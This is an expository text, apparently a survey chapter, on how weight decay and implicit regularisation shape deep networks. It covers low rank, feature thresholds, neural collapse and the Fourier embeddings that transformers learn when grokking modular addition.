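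Like the penalty |m| on a product of two weights, an L1 penalty can remove a weakly useful neuron entirely. Savarese and colleagues show that, with N training examples, at least one of the best solutions uses no more than N + 1 neurons, however wide the network is.

Other equally good solutions may use many more neurons. Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). One neuron can fit them with 2·max(0, x − 1.5), and two neurons can fit them with max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2). A curve that is flat up to x = 1, follows (x − 1)² until x = 2 and then rises with slope 2 also fits, but reproducing it exactly takes infinitely many neurons. The sum of |vᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ is 2 in all three cases, and no function that fits the data has a lower sum.

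The reason is a formula that Savarese and colleagues proved for networks with a single input. The smallest possible sum for a function f is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total change in slope. The other term matters for functions that are nearly straight lines, which have a slope but hardly bend. In the example, the slope rises from 0 to 2 in every case, so the integral is 2 whether the slope rises in one jump, two jumps or gradually. Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives one of the best solutions, but smoother functions may be equally good. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on the same ten points with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, with visibly different functions.

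*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) derives a corresponding measure of bending for networks with several inputs. It uses the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every flat slice through the input space. The measure is finite for every sufficiently smooth function, but the smoothness the result requires increases with the number of inputs.

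Without the ReLUs and with several outputs, the smallest sum of ‖vᵢ‖‖wᵢ‖ would again be the nuclear norm. A linear network can mix its hidden neurons by a rotation without changing its function, so only the directions matter. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes the function, and the L1 penalty applies to neurons instead of directions. A network with few active neurons uses few input directions, but the converse doesn't always hold, because many neurons can use the same few directions and switch on at different points.

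### A notion of rank for very deep networks

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, studied what happens to the L2 penalty as fully connected networks become very deep. Let R(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of L layers can compute f. In a deep linear network, R(f)/L approaches the rank of the matrix the network computes as L grows. Jacot asked what replaces the rank when the layers use ReLUs or similar activation functions.

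The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank are two natural ways to define the rank of a nonlinear function f. The Jacobian of f at a point is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and the Jacobian rank is the highest rank this matrix has at any point. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number k for which f can be split into two steps, one that reduces the input to k numbers and another that computes the output from them. Jacot proved that the limit of R(f)/L lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank.

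For example, a function might map x₁ and x₂ to the pair |x₁ + x₂| and max(0, x₁ + x₂). Its output is (1, 1) when the inputs sum to 1 and (1, 0) when they sum to −1. These outputs point in different directions, so a matrix that lists them has rank two. But the function depends only on the single number x₁ + x₂, so both of its nonlinear ranks are one.

The two nonlinear ranks can differ. Jacot constructed a function that maps the plane onto two crossing lines. Near almost every point, the output moves along only one line, so the Jacobian rank is one. The bottleneck rank is two, because a single number cannot continuously label all the points on the crossing lines. Jacot conjectures that the limit of R(f)/L is always the bottleneck rank, but has not proved it.

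The upper bound holds because a deep network can compute the k numbers in its early layers, copy them unchanged through the middle layers and compute the output at the end. Each copying layer needs k weights of size one, which adds k to the sum of squares. As the network gets deeper, copying layers make up almost all of it, so the average sum of squares per layer approaches k.

This preference can be too strong. For any finite set of examples, there is a function of bottleneck rank one that fits them all. It places the inputs at separate positions on a line and then follows a path through the required outputs. For a fixed training set, the best solution of a deep enough network therefore has rank approximately one, even if the true function has a higher rank. The full table for modular addition is also finite, so functions of rank one can reproduce both the correct table and any incorrect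 table that agrees with it on the training entries. Low nonlinear rank therefore cannot by itself explain why a network finds the correct table.

The rank-one solution needs larger weights as the amount of data grows. If N outputs are spread over k dimensions, the shortest path through all of them grows in proportion to N^(1−1/k). A longer path over the same range of inputs needs steeper slopes, which require larger weights. For a given depth, a function with the true rank therefore needs smaller weights than any rank-one function once there are enough examples.

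Jacot tested this with a 13-layer network trained on 500 examples of a rank-four function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The activations in the middle layers had a rank of about four, and the ReLUs had almost no effect there, as the copying argument predicts. Gradient descent never settled on too low a rank in Jacot's experiments, even in very deep networks. He suggests that it probably stops at one of the many local minima instead. The best solution is therefore a poor guide to what training finds in very deep networks.

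### Low rank from stochastic gradient descent

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, examined how stochastic gradient descent builds up a weight matrix W one step at a time, rather than which solution has the smallest penalty.

For a single training example, the gradient with respect to the matrix of a fully connected layer is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is at most one. The gradient for a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Writing Gₜ for the batch gradient at step t, without the decay term, and unrolling the last n steps gives

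W_T = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} − η[G_{T−1} + (1 − ηλ)G_{T−2} + … + (1 − ηλ)ⁿ⁻¹G_{T−n}]

The bracket has rank at most nB. The other term contains the starting matrix and all earlier updates, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Galanti and colleagues choose n large enough to make that term negligible. Converted to the convention used here, their theorem states that after enough training, W divided by its norm lies within a distance ε of a matrix of rank at most

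B ln(2/ε) / (ηλ)

For convolutional layers, which apply the same matrix to many patches of an image, the number of patches multiplies the bound. The theorem requires the ratio of the norms of W at successive steps to approach one, which happens if the norm settles at a non-zero value. It makes no assumptions about the data and does not require training to reach a minimum.

The argument works for a single matrix and doesn't need the nuclear norm. Each update has low rank, and weight decay erases older contributions to the weights, so the recent updates limit the rank of the matrix.

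But the bound is very loose. To show it could fall below the size of a real layer, Galanti and colleagues used hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, batches of only six images, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.016. At ε = 0.3, which allows an error of 30 per cent, the bound is about 7,100. With batches of 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, it is over seven million, far more than the maximum rank of any ordinary layer.

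The experiments are better evidence. Galanti and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier, including an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small transformer. They estimated the rank of each weight matrix by counting the singular values larger than about a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank, but batch size made little difference without weight decay. Test accuracy rose slightly as the batches became smaller, but Galanti and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal.

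Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, claim a much lower rank for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and a squared-error loss. In their abstract, they describe the input weight matrix as approximately rank two. That result applies when the decay strength varies between examples; for ordinary weight decay, the same theorem gives rank one.

The proof starts by assuming that the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to V is zero on every possible batch of B examples. If two batches differ in only one example, the two examples that differ must have the same loss gradient. All examples therefore share one gradient G, and G + λV = 0 gives V = −G/λ. The gradient for a single example has rank one, so V does too.

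This condition is very restrictive. Each example's gradient is a column vector times that example's input, written as a row. Two examples whose inputs point in different directions can have the same gradient only if that gradient is zero, and then V is zero as well. With ordinary data, the exact version of the theorem therefore applies only to a network whose input weights are all zero.

Chen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If every batch gradient has a norm of at most ε, V lies within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix. They tested this on California house prices with 8,192 hidden neurons and B = 16. In the last pass through the data, most batch gradients had norms below 2 and the largest was below 12. The theorem guarantees little at these settings, because with λ = 1 and a gradient norm of 2 the bound is 64, while the random matrix of the same size that they use for comparison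 has a total norm of only about 26.

The measured ranks fell as weight decay increased. On the house-price data, the stable rank of V was close to one at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but V remained almost full rank at λ = 0.01 and below. On images of handwritten digits, the stable rank fell from 600 at λ = 10⁻⁵ to about one at λ = 1. Batch size had little effect on the rank for the house-price data, unlike in Galanti and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues report better generalisation with strong decay, but they measure it as the gap between test and training error. Strong decay also raised the training error, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better predictions.

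### Short programs and small circuits

Small weights can also favour short descriptions. Musat (2026) proved that, for transformers that repeat one block and store weights at a fixed precision, the smallest squared weight norm grows in proportion to K/log₂K, where K is the length of the shortest program. The proof translates networks into programs and vice versa.

We can turn a network with s non-zero weights into a program that lists the position and value of each one. First we delete neurons with no non-zero incoming weights, since they contribute nothing. At most about s neurons remain, so each position takes about log₂ s bits. Each value takes a few more bits, so the whole list takes about s log₂ s bits. The length K of the shortest program cannot exceed this, so s must be at least about K/log₂ K.

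Musat turns an n-bit program into a network by storing the program in the positions of the non-zero weights in one large, mostly empty matrix. About n/log₂ n weights of the smallest allowed size are enough, because they can be arranged in at least 2ⁿ ways, so every possible program can have its own arrangement. A small circuit reads the matrix entry by entry, and a fixed set of other weights runs the program.

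The two estimates match only for extremely long programs. For a million-bit program, K/log₂K is about 50,000, but Musat's formula for the number of weights gives about 375,000. Even at a trillion bits, they differ by a factor of about two.

No algorithm can reliably find the smallest of these networks, because none can compute K in general. Ordinary weight decay also fails on a coarse grid of allowed values, because if it shrinks a weight by a thousandth, rounding to the nearest allowed value returns the weight to where it was. The strength of the penalty must also match the complexity of the task, which is unknown in advance. Musat also shows that very large networks with independent random weights either almost never have a small norm or almost never produce any output, so choosing weights at random does not favour short programs in the same way. He says he used language models extensively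 to construct the proofs and checked their ideas carefully.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates networks to circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size counts every operation, so a short program that runs for a long time may need a large circuit. The paper studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its result to its input. Their weights can take any value, and their blocks can differ from one another.

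Jacot's result uses a different measure from the L2 penalty. Roughly, this measure, R, is the sum over all weights of each weight's size times how strongly the output depends on it. One can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections while changing the output by no more than ε, so a network with a small R corresponds to a small circuit. Conversely, Jacot combines circuits of increasing accuracy into a ResNet with a limited R.

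The translations are not exact. Minimising R guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, so if 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit could still have about a million. Musat's theorem has no such gap in the limit and uses the ordinary weight norm, but it covers a narrower kind of network.

Jacot's theorem gives more reason for optimism about training. Finding the smallest circuit is a hard search problem, but he proves that a weighted measure of circuit size is convex up to a constant factor for functions that need more than about 1/ε² gates to approximate within an error of ε. This suggests that gradient descent could find reasonably small circuits, although he leaves a proof of convergence to future work. He chose the weighted measure over the L2 norm because the L2 norm of a deep network behaves like a rank and loses convexity. The theorem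 therefore does not show that standard weight decay finds small circuits.

### Does low rank conflict with neural collapse?

Image classifiers trained for a long time often develop a very regular structure called neural collapse. The features of an example are the values that enter the network's last layer. During neural collapse, all training examples of a class come to have nearly the same features, and the average features of different classes end up equally long and equally far apart. In networks without biases, the class averages are at right angles to each other, so K classes use K directions. (K now stands for the number of classes.)

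Researchers usually explain this with the unconstrained features model, which treats the features as freely adjustable numbers and ignores the layers that compute them. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) notes that this model defines features only for the training examples, so it cannot describe predictions on new inputs.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, added several ReLU layers after the free features, with L2 penalties on the features and on every weight matrix. They proved that neural collapse across these layers is not the best solution if there are at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes. Earlier work had shown that neural collapse is best with two layers or two classes.

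Their alternative describes each class by a pair of items. Five items form ten pairs, so ten classes need only five directions in the middle layers instead of ten. Before the last ReLU, the network combines these directions so that each hidden neuron corresponds to one pair and is positive only for classes that share no item with that pair. The ReLU sets all the other values to zero, which restores ten independent directions. The last matrix can then separate the classes. For K classes, the middle layers need a number of directions proportional to √K.

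The alternative has a lower loss because the L2 penalty on many layers acts almost like a penalty on rank. With seven layers and a large number of classes K, its loss is smaller than that of neural collapse by a factor of order K^(1/4). In every optimal solution, examples of the same class still have identical features in the last layer, so the alternative differs from neural collapse only in how the class averages are arranged.

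Súkeník and colleagues found low-rank solutions in the model and in networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, including when they used ordinary weight decay. Strong decay, high learning rates and narrow layers favoured low rank. Weaker decay, lower learning rates and wider layers led to higher ranks, and often to neural collapse, even when neural collapse wasn't the best solution. They concluded that when neural collapse appears across several layers, it results from the optimisation process rather than from a lower penalised loss.

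Garrod and Keating (*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, 2024) agree that neural collapse is generally suboptimal. They extend the result to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, and prove that as depth grows, the number of singular values that matter in the best solutions stays below a fixed limit. They argue that neural collapse remains common because it is more prevalent on the loss surface than other arrangements where training could stop.

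## At what strength does weight decay remove a feature?

Weight decay removes a feature when keeping it increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss. In linear networks, we can calculate the weight decay strength, λ, at which this happens. With two layers, features shrink steadily as λ rises and disappear one at a time, the weakest first. With three or more layers, a feature keeps much of its strength up to a certain λ, then drops abruptly to zero. These thresholds describe the solution with the lowest penalised loss, however long training takes to find it.

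### Two layers

Kobayashi and colleagues work through a network that computes ABᵀx, with a squared-error loss and whitened inputs. "Whitened" means that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and equally large, so XXᵀ = I if the columns of X are the training inputs. With the targets as the columns of Y, multiplying out the loss gives

½‖Y − WX‖² = ½‖T − W‖² + constant, where W = ABᵀ and T = YXᵀ

The best unpenalised network therefore has W = T. Each singular value s of T is the strength of one feature, meaning how strongly one pattern in the inputs goes with one pattern in the outputs. For any given singular values of W, the loss is lowest when W has the same singular vectors as T, so the problem splits into a separate one for each feature. A feature with strength s in the data and strength x in the network contributes

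½(s − x)² + λx

where λx is its share of the nuclear-norm penalty. The derivative with respect to x is x − s + λ. If s is greater than λ, the minimum is at x = s − λ. If s is at most λ, the derivative is positive for every x above zero, so the minimum is at x = 0. This rule is known as singular-value thresholding.

For example, if the strengths are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then λ = 0.4 turns them into 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Kobayashi and colleagues trained two five-by-five matrices on a target with these strengths. After 1,000 steps of gradient descent, each singular value had fallen in line with λ and vanished once λ reached s. (The caption to their figure omits the ½ in front of the squared error, but the thresholds match the version that includes it.)

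If the network stores W as a single matrix, the penalty on each feature is λx²/2 instead of λx, and the minimum is at x = s/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.4, the five strengths become 0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.71. Every feature loses the same fraction of its strength, and none vanishes at any λ.

When the two layers have different decay strengths λ₁ and λ₂, the threshold is √(λ₁λ₂), as the bound on the nuclear-norm penalty suggests. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved this in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* for networks with one output, including when the inputs are not whitened. Zero weights are optimal exactly when the average vector of input times label has length at most √(λ₁λ₂). Correlations among the inputs do not affect this condition because they enter the loss only through the square of the output, which is negligible when the weights are close to zero. Li and Huang found the same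 threshold in their model with free features, where one decay strength applies to the output matrix and the other to the features.

Training is slow near the threshold. Under gradient flow with balanced factors, x changes at the rate 2x(s − λ − x). When λ = s, this rate is −2x², and the feature's strength eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. With η = 0.001, a feature that starts at strength 1 still has strength of about 0.005 after 100,000 steps. If λ exceeds s by 0.1, its strength falls below a billionth in the same time. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, call this critical slowing down, a term from physics. The threshold therefore looks less sharp in a finite training run than it is.

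### Three or more layers

With L layers, the penalty on a feature of strength x is (λL/2)x^(2/L), so each feature now contributes

½(s − x)² + (λL/2)x^(2/L)

To find the threshold, compare strength x with strength zero. Learning the feature reduces the squared-error term by sx − x²/2 and adds (λL/2)x^(2/L) to the penalty. Dividing both by x shows that the feature is worth learning at strength x when

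s > x/2 + (λL/2)x^(2/L − 1)

With two layers, the right-hand side is x/2 + λ, which falls toward λ as x approaches zero. So as s rises past λ, the feature appears at a very low strength and grows from there.

With three layers, the right-hand side is x/2 + (3λ/2)x^(−1/3), which grows without limit as x approaches zero. A very weak feature is never worth its penalty, because the penalty per unit of strength is too high. To find the smallest s that is enough for some x, set the derivative of the right-hand side to zero:

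½ − (λ/2)x^(−4/3) = 0, so x = λ^(3/4)

At this x, the right-hand side is ½λ^(3/4) + (3/2)λ^(3/4) = 2λ^(3/4). The best solution is therefore x = 0 when s is below 2λ^(3/4). When s passes that value, the best solution jumps to x = λ^(3/4), half the feature's strength in the data.

At λ = 0.1, x jumps from zero to about 0.178 when s reaches about 0.356. A two-layer network with the same λ keeps every feature stronger than 0.1. At the jump, the penalised loss has two equal minima of 0.0632, separated by a peak of 0.0675 at x ≈ 0.029. As s increases past this point, the minimum away from zero becomes the lower one, so the best solution switches to it without passing through the values in between.

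The table gives the best strengths at λ = 0.1. For three layers, each is the larger solution x of x + λx^(−1/3) = s, or zero when s is below the threshold.

| Strength in the data | One matrix | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At λ = 0.4, a two-layer network keeps three of these features. The threshold for a three-layer network is 1.006, and all of these features are below it, so the best three-layer network outputs zero for every input.

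The same calculation for any L above 2 gives a jump to

x = (λ(L − 2))^(L/(2L − 2)) at s = x(L − 1)/(L − 2)

At λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.51 for four layers and 0.63 for five. The relative difference between two and three layers is larger when λ is small. At λ = 0.0001, a two-layer network drops features weaker than 0.0001, while a three-layer network drops those weaker than 0.002. Ziyin and colleagues recommend weaker decay for deeper networks for similar reasons.

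A phase transition is second-order if the system changes continuously and first-order if it jumps between two states. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that, as weight decay varies, networks with one hidden layer have second-order transitions and deeper networks have first-order ones. Ladewig and colleagues extend the analysis to deep linear networks with any number of outputs, where features vanish one by one as λ rises. Nonlinear networks seem to behave similarly. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports several transitions in a classifier of handwritten digits, each corresponding to the learning or unlearning of features.

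Because there are two minima, the result also depends on how λ changes during training. For a three-layer network and a feature with s = 1, zero is the better solution once λ passes (s/2)^(4/3) ≈ 0.40. But the nonzero minimum exists up to λ = 3(s/4)^(4/3) ≈ 0.47, so if we train with weak decay and then raise λ slowly, the feature survives until that point. Lowering λ again doesn't bring it back, because zero remains a local minimum however small λ becomes.

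### The trap at zero

To see why, suppose that all L layers carry a feature with the same weight w, so that x = w^L. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at the rate

w^(L − 1)(s − w^L) − λw

The first term comes from the loss and the second from weight decay. With three or more layers, the first term shrinks faster than the second as w approaches zero, so for any values of s and λ, weight decay shrinks w toward zero once w is small enough.

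For s = 1 and λ = 0.1, weights decay to zero if they start below about 0.10 in a three-layer network or 0.32 in a four-layer one. A three-layer network that starts with w = 0.09 therefore ends with a penalised loss of 0.5, although a solution with a loss of 0.145 exists. Small starting weights often help a network without weight decay find low-rank solutions, but they can stop a deep network with weight decay from learning anything.

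Ziyin and colleagues proved that, with weight decay, zero is a local minimum in all deep linear networks with at least two hidden layers and one output. Zero can be a non-global local minimum only if the network has both depth and weight decay. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) shows that without a penalty, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared-error loss is a global minimum if the inputs and targets have full row rank.

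It is less clear how often training from standard starting weights gets stuck at zero. Ziyin and colleagues estimate that this happens when the correlation between inputs and label is much weaker than λ/√d, where d is the width of the network. When they trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on synthetic tasks, the networks got stuck at zero if the correlation was weak, while linear regression did not. But for whitened inputs and three layers, a correlation below λ/√32 is also below 2λ^(3/4) at any realistic λ. In that range, zero is the best solution as well as a local minimum, so getting stuck there does not mean that training missed a better one.

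Training can stop at zero or at several other points. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies every stationary point of a deep linear network with a fully known target matrix. With three or more layers, each local minimum keeps some number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. In the example from the table, with three layers and λ = 0.1, four of the five features are strong enough to have a minimum away from zero, so there are local minima with zero, one, two, three and four features. The one with four is the best.

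A solution that keeps a weaker feature and drops a stronger one is a saddle point, because rotating the weights towards the stronger feature lowers the loss without changing the penalty. Except at the values of λ where a minimum appears or disappears, all the saddles are strict, so gradient descent from a random start almost always ends at a local minimum. Which minimum it reaches depends on the starting weights.

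### Noise does not follow the loss

Noise can move training between these minima, but not necessarily to the one with the lowest loss. A common simplified model of stochastic gradient descent adds noise of the same size everywhere. In that model, training can jump in both directions and spends more time at minima with lower loss. Wang and Jacot found that in deep linear networks, training can jump to lower rank but not back, which does not fit this model.

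A noisy run can therefore permanently lose even a feature that lowers the penalised loss, so comparing penalised losses doesn't predict where the run ends. To use the jumps to lower rank without losing too many directions, Wang and Jacot alternated between strong decay (λ = 0.2, η = 0.4) and weak decay (λ = 0.002, η = 0.1) on their two-by-two completion task (both settings are converted to the convention used here). In five runs, every jump happened during strong decay, and the network fitted the data closely in the weak-decay period that followed.

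### Comparing any two solutions

The reasoning behind the jump applies to any pair of solutions in any network. Let solution a have loss La and solution b have loss Lb, and let Ra and Rb be half the sums of their squared weights. Suppose a fits the data better but has larger weights, so La < Lb and Ra > Rb. Solution a has the lower penalised loss when La + λRa < Lb + λRb, which means

λ < (Lb − La)/(Ra − Rb)

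The threshold is the improvement in fit divided by the extra weight needed to get it.

For a three-layer network and a feature with s = 1, let b be the solution with all weights at zero, which has a loss of ½. If a fits the feature exactly, its loss is zero and Ra is 3/2, so the formula gives λ = 1/3. The correct threshold is about 0.40, because the best non-zero solution changes with λ. At the threshold, that solution has x = ½, a loss of 1/8 and Ra = (3/2)(½)^(2/3) ≈ 0.945, so λ = (3/8)/0.945 ≈ 0.40. The formula is exact for fixed solutions, but it gives the true threshold only when each solution is the best of its kind at that λ.

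If a and b both fit the training data exactly, the numerator is zero, and the solution with smaller weights has the lower penalised loss at every positive λ. This includes the case where b generalises and a memorises. As λ approaches zero, the best solution overall approaches the exact fit with the smallest norm. The proof is short. Let R* be half the squared norm of that fit, and set the lowest possible loss to zero. For any λ, the best solution has some loss L and half squared norm R with

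L + λR ≤ λR*

because the exact fit is one of the candidates. L cannot be negative, so R is at most R*, and L is at most λR*. As λ approaches zero, L does too, while the norm never exceeds that of the smallest exact fit. In the limit, the solution fits exactly and has the smallest possible norm.

With unlimited training, weight decay therefore favours small exact fits at every positive λ, however small. The preference disappears at λ = 0, and it acts very slowly when λ is small. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.001, a weight that doesn't affect the loss takes about 700 million steps to halve. If an experiment finds a lower limit on λ, that limit therefore depends on how long the network was trained, as long as the run could eventually have reached the smallest fit. A deep network may instead have settled in another local minimum.

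The proof assumes some finite set of weights reaches the lowest possible loss. This holds for squared error when the network can fit the data, but not for cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the weights of a correct classifier grow. The limit also favours the correct rule only if that rule needs smaller weights than every other exact fit.

### When memorising stops being a minimum

A threshold of this kind also applies to memorising individual examples. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies denoising autoencoders, which are networks trained to remove random noise from images. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, rely on networks trained for this task. The paper analyses a denoising autoencoder with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases. The loss is the average squared error over n training images.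 Both the loss and the penalty omit the factor of ½, so the paper's λ matches the one used here.

They proved that if

nλ < the smallest value of ‖xᵢ‖² over the training images xᵢ

then the loss has a local minimum at which the network memorises every image. Each image has its own hidden neuron, whose incoming and outgoing weights are both multiples of that image. The neuron responds to noisy versions of its own image and outputs a scaled copy of it.

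The bound follows from the same thresholding as in a two-layer linear network. Write m for ‖xᵢ‖², σ for the size of the noise and α for the scale of the copy. Multiplied by n, the terms for one image are

m(1 − α)² + σ²α² + 2nλα

The first term is the error in the copy, the second is the noise that passes through the neuron, and the third is the penalty. The minimum is at α = (m − nλ)/(m + σ²), or at zero if nλ is at least m. As λ rises, the network therefore drops the images with the smallest norms first, and it can still memorise others when the bound for the full set no longer holds.

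The theorem requires at least as many hidden neurons as images, and every pair of images must be negatively correlated, so that each neuron responds to only one image. A space with d dimensions can contain at most d + 1 such images. The theorem proves that the memorising minimum exists, but not that training reaches it or that it is the best solution. The main experiments compared networks trained on five face images with networks trained on 10,000, so they test the effect of dataset size more than the bound on λ.

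The factor n arises because memorising an image improves only one of the n terms in the average loss, while the neuron that memorises it incurs the full penalty. With 1,000 images of squared length 1, memorising them requires λ below 0.001. The threshold for a feature that many images share does not fall with n. If half of the images form one cluster, and their average squared component along some direction is 0.1, the formula for shared features gives that direction a threshold of λ = 0.05. Between these two thresholds, weight decay prevents the network from memorising an image that appears only once in this way, but leaves the shared direction in place. An image that appears c times in the training set has a threshold c times as high, so at λ = 0.01 a network could still memorise an image that appears twenty times among the 1,000.

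## Which embeddings do networks learn for modular addition?

Small networks that learn modular addition usually place the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around one or more circles. Each circle is made of a cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency, and the later layers combine these waves to add the angles of the two inputs. Transformers trained with weight decay typically use only a handful of frequencies, so their embedding matrices have about ten independent directions out of a possible hundred or more. Networks with one hidden layer often use every available frequency, so small weights do not always produce a low-rank embedding matrix.

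### Adding on a circle

Take p = 7 and a single frequency, and write w = 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The embedding of a number a is (cos wa, sin wa):

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Two trigonometric identities add the angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

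sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 3 + 5, they give (0.62, 0.78), which is the embedding of 1. This is correct because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Adding 7 is a full turn around the circle, so 8 lands on the same point as 1.

The network scores each possible answer c by taking the dot product of this result with (cos wc, sin wc), which equals cos w(a + b − c). The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.62, 3 and 6 get −0.22, and 4 and 5 get −0.90.

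Frequency k replaces w with 2πk/p, so that consecutive numbers are k steps apart on the circle. An odd prime p has (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, or three for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113. One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer then outscores the nearest wrong answer by only 0.38 at p = 7 and 0.0015 at p = 113. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens this gap. With p = 113, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

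With k frequencies, every column of the embedding matrix is a combination of the same 2k waves, so the matrix has rank at most 2k. Adding a constant vector to every embedding can raise this limit by one. In the example with p = 7, the cosine and sine columns are perpendicular and equally long, so both singular values are 1.87 and the effective rank is exactly 2. A network that memorises the table can give each number an unrelated embedding, so its rank can be as high as p.

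### A transformer that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a small transformer does modular addition. The transformer had one layer, 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and 512 hidden ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and after about 10,000 steps it also got nearly all the held-out pairs right.

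A Fourier transform rewrites each column of the embedding matrix as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 frequencies were noticeably present, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embeddings were wide enough to represent all 56, which need 112 directions, so limited width does not explain why the network used so few. Four more runs with different random starting weights each learned three or four frequencies, which varied between runs.

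The identities require products of waves. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies a vector that depends on one number by a weight that depends on both. Two of the four heads did this, and the other two mainly made the embeddings larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding matrix small and that the network uses the second pair of heads to compensate.

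For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a quadratic formula in the cosine and sine of a single frequency explained at least 85 per cent of the neuron's variance. The matrix that turns the hidden neurons into scores had a rank of about ten. The cosines and sines of the five frequencies reproduced it with an error below 0.55 per cent of its Frobenius norm.

Waves could fit the weights well without affecting the answers, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the calculation and found that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the hidden neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

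### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track how the solution developed. They measured the loss when the scores contain only these frequencies, which shows how well the circular solution works by itself. They also measured the training loss when these frequencies are removed from the scores, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

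In the first 1,400 steps, the memorisation phase, the training loss fell just as well without the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit formation phase, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the loss with only the five frequencies began to fall and the loss without them rose. The network was replacing memorised answers with the circular calculation. In the cleanup phase, up to step 14,000, what remained of the memorised solution disappeared and the test loss dropped suddenly.

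The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. Their measures also require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so the researchers could not have used them to predict when this run would generalise.

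Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with one or two layers, with p = 53, 109 and 113, and with different amounts of data. All the networks that generalised with weight decay used some version of the same method, with two to five frequencies. They also replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Many of these networks generalised too, but they used five to nine frequencies, and their embeddings were much less concentrated on them. The embeddings' Gini coefficient, which is zero if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches one if a few dominate, was between 0.19 and 0.26 with dropout and between 0.55 and 0.80 with weight decay. This suggests that weight decay helps reduce the number of frequencies, although Nanda and colleagues point out that the dropout networks may have needed longer training.

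### Parallelograms in plain addition

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) had already connected regular embeddings with generalisation, mainly using ordinary rather than modular addition. Their model adds the embeddings of a and b and passes the sum to a small decoder network. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives an input it has already learned to label 14, so it also gets 5 + 9 right.

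Four embeddings with this property form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of a set of embeddings by counting its parallelograms, within a small tolerance, and dividing by the number of combinations of four numbers for which i + j = m + n. Evenly spaced embeddings on a line score 1, and random embeddings almost certainly score 0. They also used the parallelograms to predict each network's accuracy on the full table, and the predictions agreed well with the actual accuracy across different amounts of training data.

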